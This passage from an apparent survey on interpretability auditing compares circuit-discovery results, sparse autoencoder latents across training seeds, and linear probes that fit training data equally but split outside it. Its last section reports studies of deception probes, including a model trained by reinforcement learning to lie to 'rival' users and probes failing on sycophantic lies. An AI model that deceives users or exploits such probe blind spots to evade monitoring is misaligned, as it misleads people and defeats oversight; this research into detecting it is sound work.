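Failing to find specialization means little unless the tests could have detected it. Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two mechanisms. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt, as before, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating the later attention heads disrupted only the copying, and ablating the later MLPs disrupted only the memorised answers.

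The same procedure gave a very different result on those six networks. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the procedure detects two mechanisms that use separate kinds of component, but a pretrained model might separate its mechanisms much less cleanly.

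The other limit is statistical power. Each model had 15 comparisons between a circuit's accuracy on its own band and the accuracy of other bands' circuits on that band. With 15 comparisons, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because the comparisons come from only three draws and are not independent.

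The test detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method, since it vanished when they replaced activations with zero. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left hardly any room for an advantage to appear. With average activations instead, the estimated advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, but it was not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization therefore remains possible. Specialization could also exist at particular token positions and go undetected, because their circuits keep or drop each edge at all positions together.

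A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model has to prefer "are" to "is". The circuits again differed in structure, and transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. One of the five models had a detectable advantage of 1.9 points on the circuit's own band.

### Settings that change the claim

Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, keeping the task fixed and varying the analyst's choices. The grid combined seven discovery objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four ways of corrupting the prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds for selecting prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Before the main run, Mahale registered the plan, the decision rules and the code that turns a circuit into a statement.

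That code reports whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same statement for the same circuit.

The plan had 18,480 specifications (full combinations of settings). One objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840. The threshold rule accepted no circuit in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a claim. The rule discarded 78% of the specifications that used sufficiency as the metric, but 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. A circuit can do well on comprehensiveness without being able to perform the task alone. Because the rule discarded so few of these specifications, comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%.

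Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random give different claims. With $N$ specifications, of which $n_c$ give claim $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The result was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if nine claims had been equally common. Early layers accounted for 47.9% of the claims and late layers for 43.6%. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", at 41.1%, followed by "late layers, sparse". Even the loosest version of Mahale's rule for accepting a claim requires 80%.

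No single setting accounted for the flips. If every analyst used the same metric, the flip rate would fall to 59.4%. Agreeing on any other setting would lower the rate by at most about 3 percentage points, and agreeing on the seed would lower it by 0.1.

The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, but this figure is less informative than it seems because the circuits varied so much in size. A third of them had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges can overlap by at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of it.

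### Why fixing the circuit size lowers the flip rate

Circuit size affects the flip rate partly because the statement includes a size label, so the statements for a large and a small circuit can differ even when they give the same location. Leaving the label out reduces the flip rate from 73.2% to 57.3%.

Circuit size is also correlated with location. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, which the counts imply was "early layers, distributed", and they make up 87% of the specifications behind it. "Late layers, sparse" therefore came only from small circuits. So the headline contradiction between early and late layers is largely a contrast between very large circuits and very small ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left out the size label, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

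But that figure is an average over very different cases, as the rates for the full claim show:

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Equal-sized pairs with different claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% |
| 20 to 2,000 | 2,377 | 34% to 58%, depending on size |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% |

A circuit with thousands of edges probably touches nearly all of the model's 156 heads and MLPs, so the rule can't tell such circuits apart. The zeros may reflect how coarse the statement is more than agreement about the mechanism. Without the two largest sizes, about 45% of equal-sized pairs disagree. With size fixed, the flip rate on the full claim was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for random sets of edges. The search is finding something real, but its results still often contradict one another.

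### Do the circuits compute the same thing?

Mahale's evidence against a single mechanism is the low agreement between circuits about which prompts they got right. An average pair agreed on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the two circuits' successes were unrelated. Here $p_e$ was also about 60%, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

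Low kappa is not enough to show that two circuits use different mechanisms, because the study that reached the opposite conclusion also found low values. For the models above 70 million parameters, Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, yet kappa was near zero for pairs from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands. When two circuits are each right 95% of the time, kappa depends on whether their few errors fall on the same examples. Those errors may be accidents of the ablation, in which case two circuits with the same mechanism would still have a low kappa.

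The low kappa among Mahale's smallest circuits can be explained by their poor performance. They were right about 51% of the time, which is close to chance if "right" means preferring the correct one of two names, as it usually does on this task. Circuits that can barely do the task will not agree about it, and they are also poor examples of explanations that fit equally well.

It is also unclear from Mahale's paper whether two circuits being compared were always tested on the same prompts, since the seeds select the prompts. If they were not, a kappa near zero would be expected. The same problem could affect the same-band pairs in the earlier study, from which Mahale took the agreement measure, because those pairs come from different draws with separate test sets.

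The two studies differ in almost every other respect as well:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Copying a word after a repeated sequence | Indirect object identification |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and sample | Search settings, prompts and sample |
| Circuit size | About 400 to 3,600 edges on average, depending on the model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
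| Discarded | None of 75 | 52% of specifications |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's, above 70M parameters | 51% to 95%, rising with size |

Both could therefore be right about their own circuits. Copying probably has a single mechanism in these models, and Makou and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. Indirect object identification may have more than one.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* provides the most useful evidence here because it studied Mahale's task and model using circuits that work. Twenty runs with the overlap penalty produced circuits with an average accuracy above 99%. Together they used 7,382 edges, only 11 of which appeared in all twenty circuits. Those 11 edges alone were enough to favour the right name on more than 90% of prompts, and three of them were enough on 86.7%. This favours a common core, since a tiny overlap can evidently contain most of the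 mechanism. The Jaccard index can be low even then, because it counts crucial and useless edges equally.

Some accurate circuits do without the core, though. Removing its three edges from the circuits already found cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that could not use those edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the whole task. But when the prompts were split by the order of the two names, the search found sparse, accurate circuits for each order, still without any of the three edges. GPT-2 small may therefore use different routes for different prompts, and an auditor who pools the prompts would not notice.

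None of this resolves the problem with the statements in Mahale's study, because two interchangeable circuits in different layers would still lead two auditors to file contradictory claims about location.

### An experiment that would settle it

To settle whether accurate circuits share a mechanism, researchers would have to apply both designs to the same task in the same network. They could vary Mahale's settings on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, but fix the circuit size and keep only circuits that reach a preset accuracy in an edge-level test. They would then test all the circuits on the same prompts, with the same corrupted versions, and analyse the two name orders separately.

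They would also need a ceiling for kappa, which they could estimate by running one circuit twice with different corrupted prompts and measuring how consistently its errors repeat. If the two runs barely agree beyond chance, low agreement between two different circuits is not evidence of two mechanisms.

Next, they could search for prompts on which two circuits give different answers and check which answer matches the full network's. They could also remove the edges unique to one circuit from the full network and check whether the other circuit still produces the behaviour. If the circuits share a mechanism, they should disagree no more often than a single circuit disagrees with itself, and each should do well on prompts chosen to suit the other. If the mechanisms differ, the disagreements should depend on some property of the prompt, such as name order, and should recur on new prompts with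 that property.

Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, one of the models in the earlier study, with a smaller grid of 924 search runs. It will use the same task and settings, but fewer seeds. It can show whether the high flip rate is specific to GPT-2 small, but not whether accurate circuits of equal size compute different things.

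## Comparing feature dictionaries across training runs

Unlike the parts of a circuit, which the network already has, the latents of a feature dictionary come from a second training process that starts from random numbers. Two auditors who train the same sparse autoencoder on the same network with different random seeds can end up with different latents that reconstruct the activations equally well. Before an auditor reports that a network represents postcodes because one latent switches on for them, she needs to know whether another run would have produced that latent.

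### Why reconstruction cannot fix the directions

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ into the code $z = \max(0,\, Wh + b)$ and reconstructs $h$ as $Dz$, plus a constant offset omitted here. The rows of $W$ are encoder directions, which determine when each latent switches on, and the columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of $D$ are the dictionary's directions. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$. Researchers usually hold the columns of $D$ at length 1, because otherwise longer columns and smaller codes would give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

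The reconstruction error cannot determine the directions. For any rotation $R$,

$$(DR)(R^\top z) = Dz,$$

so rotating the directions and rotating the codes back leaves the output unchanged. Only the sparsity penalty can break the tie.

Whether it does depends on the data, as a two-dimensional example shows. Codes can't be negative, so let the dictionary contain two perpendicular directions and their negatives. Suppose every data point lies at distance 1 from the origin and the dictionary reconstructs it exactly. If a point is at angle $\theta$ and the dictionary is rotated by $\phi$ from the axes, the penalty is $|\cos(\theta - \phi)| + |\sin(\theta - \phi)|$.

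| Data points | Dictionary aligned with the axes | Dictionary turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| On the axes | 1 | 1.414 |
| Spread evenly round a circle | 1.273 | 1.273 |

When the points lie on the axes, the dictionary aligned with those axes has the lowest L1 penalty. When they are spread evenly around a circle, every orientation has the same average penalty, $4/\pi$ (about 1.273), so the random seed determines which orientation training reaches. Adding latents to give eight evenly spaced directions lowers the average penalty to 1.055, but it is still the same in every orientation.

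Under stronger conditions, sparsity can determine a dictionary uniquely, up to trivial changes. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that relies on the spark condition, which holds if no two different codes with at most $k$ active entries give the same output. If two dictionaries of $m$ latents both meet this condition and exactly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied set of activations, using $k$ latents for each activation, they are identical apart from the order and scaling of their latents. A set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitable activations is enough.

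That number is 940,800 for the small artificial test that Song and colleagues ran, with 16 latents and three active at a time. Their autoencoders recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97 after training on only 50,000 points. But for 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number exceeds $10^{360}$, so the theorem gives no guarantee in practice. The condition also fails when too many directions lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. For example, three different directions in one plane violate it if two can be active at once, because each is a combination of the other two.

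### How the matching rule changes the answer

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so a comparison starts by pairing them. Researchers usually do this by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the closest one in the other dictionary, so several latents may share a partner. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The choice between the two methods matters little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents they matched.

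How a researcher summarises the cosines matters much more. Suppose 60% of latents have a partner at a cosine of 0.95 and the other 40% have one at 0.5. The average is 0.77, but only 60% of the latents pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues report an average of 0.80 for dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. For the same model, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared only 42% of them. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions lead to the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. These figures don't contradict each other, since the two studies also examined different parts of the model and Song and colleagues selected the training settings with the highest agreement.

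Smaller conventions also affect the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine, so opposite directions count as a match even though a latent can only add its direction, never subtract it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the sign when comparing crosscoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, and leaves out latents that never switch on in the test data.

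An offset shared by all activations can inflate every cosine similarity. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activations from Pythia-160M and found that the cluster centres had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.36. After they subtracted the mean activation, the average was close to zero.

The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of just over 45 degrees. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. But in a plane the threshold is so lenient that the aligned and turned dictionaries in the example would match completely, with every matched pair at a cosine of 0.707.

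### How much recurs

Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, two 131,000-latent dictionaries shared 30% of their latents. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of latents that appeared in only one. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, that share was still about 35%.

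The unmatched latents were often meaningful. One switched on for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. The algorithm paired it with a nearly perpendicular latent (cosine 0.10). An auditor with a single dictionary is therefore likely to miss patterns that another run would reveal.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence latent by latent. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, took one as the reference, and calculated for each of its latents $i$

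$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\right],$$

the fraction of the other dictionaries that contain a close neighbour. The average was about 0.75. Around 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

The stable latents contributed most to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues left some latents out of the reconstruction, put the result back into the network and measured how much both got worse. Removing unstable latents did little harm to either, even when they removed four for every stable one. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so four unstable latents had more activations in total than one stable latent.

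These are averages over ordinary text, but an audit often concerns rare behaviour. Song and colleagues found that rare latents are the least reproducible. Those that activated fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

More training reduces instability but does not eliminate it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

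The type of autoencoder also matters, though studies disagree about how. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest entries of the code instead of penalising its size. Paulo and Belrose found them more dependent on the seed than autoencoders with the penalty, and Song and colleagues found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung note that differences in the number of dead latents, which never switch on, may explain part of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues agree with Paulo and Belrose, but their more stable autoencoders explained less of the variance in the activations. With about the same number of active latents, autoencoders with the penalty had 81% stable latents and explained 83% of the variance, while TopK autoencoders had 52% and explained 89%.

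### Matched latents that behave differently

Two latents can point the same way and switch on for different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what latents do. Li trained five dictionaries in each of three settings, using the vision networks DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each sampled latent, Li removed its contribution from the activations and recorded the change in the network's output, $\delta$. Li then did the same with its one-to-one match from another seed, which gave a change $\delta'$. The pair passed if

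$$\frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

with the sums taken over a set of images.

The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. In the setting with the lowest rate, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 still failed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so pairs rarely pass by chance.

Running the rest of the network for every removal is expensive, but most of the answer is available at the layer itself. The same error, calculated from what the two latents add to the activations, is

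$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' codes across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the codes' overall sizes. A limit of 0.25 on this quantity wrongly predicted the outcome for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting.

By this formula, the smallest possible error for a given $c$ is $1 - c^2$, so a pair with a decoder cosine below 0.866 cannot meet the error limit. Li's own cosine rule, fitted to a separate setting, required 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. Meeting the usual threshold of 0.7 is evidence that two latents are related, but it isn't enough to treat them as interchangeable.

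### When the subspace recurs and the latents do not

In the circle example, every run finds the same plane but different directions inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents arise this way. They tested the idea on artificial data with 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Across seeds, the 80 features recurred almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time, which is consistent with the spark condition failing in a crowded plane.

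The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. But the effective dimension of that span was 59% to 65% of the activation space, or roughly 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, and a subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of the squared length of a random direction by chance. The unstable latents are evidently more concentrated in some regions than others, since the stable ones had an effective dimension of about 80%. Their span is still much larger than a small subspace that an auditor could name, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that unstable latents may not all have this origin.

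An auditor would have to look for smaller groups, such as all the latents in each run that switch on for postcodes. Let $U_A$ be a matrix whose $r$ perpendicular unit columns span the group from run A, and let $d_j$ be the directions of the $n$ latents in the group from run B. The fraction of run B's group that lies inside run A's subspace is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|U_A^\top d_j\|_2^2.$$

The fraction is 1 if the subspace contains all of the directions, and it averages $r/d$ for random directions in $d$ dimensions, where $r$ is the dimension of the subspace. For a plane in 768 dimensions, this chance level is about 0.003. The two dictionaries in the plane score 1, although none of their cosines exceeds 0.707. The auditor should calculate the fraction both ways, since a small group can lie inside a much larger one.

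Even when a subspace recurs across runs, combinations of latents in one run may fail to reproduce a latent in another. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary to the contribution of one latent in the first. Depending on the setting, between 544 and 2,048 latents had no strong match, and at most 11 of these passed the output test. Two runs may span the same subspace but divide the inputs differently within it. To test a claim about a subspace, the auditor should remove the activation's whole component within it and check how the output changes.

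### Dictionary size

The auditor also has to choose the number of latents, and different sizes give different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. It added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary one at a time.

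Adding latents that had no neighbour in the smaller dictionary with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more tended to improve its reconstruction, so these latents held information that it lacked. There were 657 such latents, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding latents with a close neighbour tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, which is another reason not to reuse 0.7 for other models.

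Some of the extra latents are finer versions of coarse ones, as in the earlier example of "bank". Researchers call this feature splitting, and both dictionaries can be right.

Other latents combine features that the network may hold separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary of those six directions represents a blue square with two entries of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary of the nine colour-shape combinations represents it with one entry of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a single "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

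To look for latents that combine simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. These decompositions explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the simpler parts left much of what distinguishes the latents unexplained.

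Larger dictionaries are also less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of latents shared across runs fell as the number of latents grew. In one layer of DINOv2, halving the dictionary from 6,144 latents to 3,072 raised the pass rate on Li's output test from 41% to 70%.

### Training for stability

Several methods try to make separate runs agree. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tie each latent's encoder direction $w_i$ to its decoder direction $d_i$ by requiring $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. The motive comes from the simplest case. If one latent has to reconstruct a vector $x$ alone and without a bias, then $x = (w \cdot x)\,d$, so $x$ is a multiple of $d$ and $w \cdot d$ must equal 1. To enforce this, they train a free vector $a_i$ and set

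$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i.$$

On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of about 65,000 latents trained from different seeds stayed more similar to each other throughout training than standard dictionaries did, and their reconstruction was also better. Part of the gain in stability may come from having almost no dead latents, whereas about 20% of the latents in a standard dictionary of 4,096 were dead. A latent that never activates gets little signal from the data, so there is no reason to expect it to converge.

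Archetypal dictionaries restrict the directions instead. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) clusters the activations and makes each direction a weighted average of the cluster centres plus a small correction. On DINOv2, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

Brzozowski and Chung object that the runs were never apart. In the published code, each direction starts exactly on a cluster centre, and the centres are the same in every run. To separate the effect of the restriction from that of the shared start, they gave an ordinary autoencoder the same starting directions. These are the average distances (1 minus the cosine) between matched directions from two runs:

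| | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary autoencoder was the most stable of the three once it had the shared start. In a further test on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal version random starting directions. Its runs began 0.88 apart and ended 0.35 apart, while runs of the ordinary autoencoder ended 0.17 apart. The tests covered only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with one set of training settings, but they show that the shared start can produce the reported kind of stability without the archetypal restriction. Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the data determine the dictionary, the distance should start high and fall.

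Ensembles combine the latents of several dictionaries. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) either pool dictionaries trained from different seeds or train each new dictionary on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. On Gemma 2 2B, pooling eight dictionaries gave a stability score of 0.63, compared with 0.27 for one large dictionary with the same total number of latents.

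A weakness of the score is that pooling can raise it without changing any latent's direction. The score uses each latent's best match anywhere in four other ensembles. With pooling, those ensembles contain 32 separately trained dictionaries instead of four, so a close match is more likely. Pooling also leaves duplicates. When Gadgil and colleagues removed the 20 latents most associated with gender from a classifier of professions, the pooled dictionary did worse than the single large one, probably because copies of those latents remained.

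Gerasimov and colleagues avoided duplicates by merging near-identical latents from several runs. They then built a dictionary of the usual size from the latents that recurred most often and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The brief training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

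### Whether stability is evidence of truth

If runs with different random seeds learn the same latent, it is not an artifact of the seed. Recurrence also distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across runs fell sharply, yet automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well. A plausible description is therefore weaker evidence than recurrence that a latent reflects something the network learned.

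But every run uses the same method, so any bias in the method will recur too. If the sparsity penalty favours "blue square", it does so in every run. Fel and colleagues tested the methods more directly by also measuring how well each one recovered known objects from collages of images. On DINOv2, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method, had the highest stability (0.93) and the lowest accuracy (76%). The TopK autoencoder had a stability of 0.54 and an accuracy of 81%. The archetypal version did well on both measures, with an accuracy of 94%. The objection about its starting point does not apply to its accuracy.

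Instability across training runs does not show that a latent is false. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but matched one another at 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to spare capacity, which allows different runs to produce different, equally good latents for the same feature. The surplus latents may also account for much of the gap because the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matched latents, while the comparison between runs includes all 160.

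Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a useful division is worth more if other researchers can reproduce it. Both points hold for an audit. A second auditor can check a claim about an individual latent only if that latent is stable across training runs. To claim that the network uses what the latent represents, the auditor also needs interventions.

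### Training, matching and reporting

Before training, the auditor should fix the layer, the dictionary sizes, the matching rule and its thresholds. She should then train several dictionaries at each size, varying both the starting weights and the order of the data, and check that the runs start out different and converge. This takes little compute for small models. Brzozowski and Chung trained each dictionary in about 13 minutes on one GPU. Repeating the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights shows how much agreement the method produces by itself.

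The number of training runs limits how confidently a researcher can claim that a latent recurs. If a latent from one dictionary recurs in all $N$ others, the 95% lower bound on its chance of recurring in a new one is $0.05^{1/N}$. This bound is 0.47 with five dictionaries in total ($N = 4$), 0.72 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. It is valid if she chose the latent before checking its recurrence, but too high if she chose it because it recurred.

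She can match the latents by cosine after subtracting the mean activation, then compare their codes on new inputs. For the few latents that the audit depends on, she should also remove each match in turn and compare the effects on the output. If no single latent recurs, she can look for a small recurring subspace and test that. In the invented case of the bank's loan network, the results might support one of these statements:

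| Result across ten dictionaries | Statement in the report |
|---|---|
| A latent recurs, and removing its matches has the same effect | "All ten dictionaries contain a latent for postcodes, and removing it changes 6% of decisions." |
| The latents differ, but a small subspace recurs | "Removing a three-dimensional subspace that carries postcode information changes 6% of decisions. The individual latents within it depend on the training run." |
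| Neither recurs | "One dictionary in ten contained a latent for postcodes. This is a lead for further tests." |

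## Comparing probes that score alike

A probe learns its direction from labelled examples, so it is less free to rotate than a feature dictionary. The labels specify which examples should score high and which low, but they seldom determine a single direction, so two probes with perfect scores on the same examples can classify a new example in opposite ways.

### Why the labels leave the direction open

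A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$ and answers yes if the score is positive. Suppose an auditor has 700 training examples, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. These vectors span at most 700 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,396 dimensions perpendicular to all of them. For any vector $u$ in that remainder and any training example $h_i$,

$$(w + u)\cdot h_i = w \cdot h_i,$$

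so adding $u$ to the probe leaves every training score as it was. It does change the score of a new activation that has a component along $u$.

Standard training hides this freedom because the usual penalty on the squared length of $w$ leaves the probe with no component perpendicular to the training data, so refitting gives the same probe each time. But the penalty is a convention and provides no evidence about the network. Having more examples than dimensions may not help much either. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the activations for their truth datasets had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The data barely constrain a probe in the other dimensions.

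When two properties always coincide in the training data, more data of the same kind doesn't help separate them. Suppose every true statement in the training set comes from a textbook and every false one is informal. Suppose also that the activation is just a pair of numbers, the first for truth (1 if true, −1 if false) and the second for style (1 if textbook, −1 if informal).

| Probe weights | True, textbook (1, 1) | False, informal (−1, −1) | True, informal (1, −1) |
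|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), truth only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), style only | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), both | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three probes classify the training data perfectly, as well as any held-out data in which truth and style coincide in the same way. The length penalty favours the third probe because its squared length is 0.5, compared with 1 for the others. With standard settings, the auditor therefore gets a probe that mixes truth and style and places a true statement in informal style on its decision boundary.

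*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports such a mixture in probes that detect malicious prompts. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The probes reached 0.998 on familiar datasets, but the best kind averaged 0.918 on datasets left out of training. The paper attributes the drop to training data in which intent correlates with surface features of each dataset.

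### Probes that agree in training and split outside it

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a real experiment that parallels the truth-and-style example. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. The true bit and the prescribed answer differ on rival trials but are the same on ally trials, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be reading either.

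Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. This is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, because the two labels are opposites on those trials. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth, though an auditor with only these probes might conclude that it had. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000. But they had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. They may also be reading a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.

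The clearest tie came from an experiment, this time in Llama-3.1-8B, that changed only the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one wording, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on that wording's ally trials with a frozen probe from a reference wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same set of roughly 150 rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

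Across 14 wordings, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the frozen probe between 0.875 and 1.000. An auditor who refits for each condition may therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Freezing is also risky, because in a version of the game where the model must compare two quantities to work out the bit, directions frozen on the original game scored as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000.

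Probes from different layers can also tie. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, while those from the middle layers did well. A probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together would behave like the early ones, because a match makes the original kind of statement true and the negated kind false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that most probes of a model's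 uncertainty failed outside their training distribution, and that one of them degraded less when it read a middle layer instead of the last.

Probes that seem quite general can still fail on some new kinds of data. Ying and colleagues trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so there is a direction that works for sycophantic lies as well as the five kinds of truth, but training on one kind of truth did not find it.

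How well a deception probe performs depends heavily on the prompts used to train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether the model was under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes did on real deception, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. On one set of lies told under pressure, training with the default instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, and training with instructions about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697.

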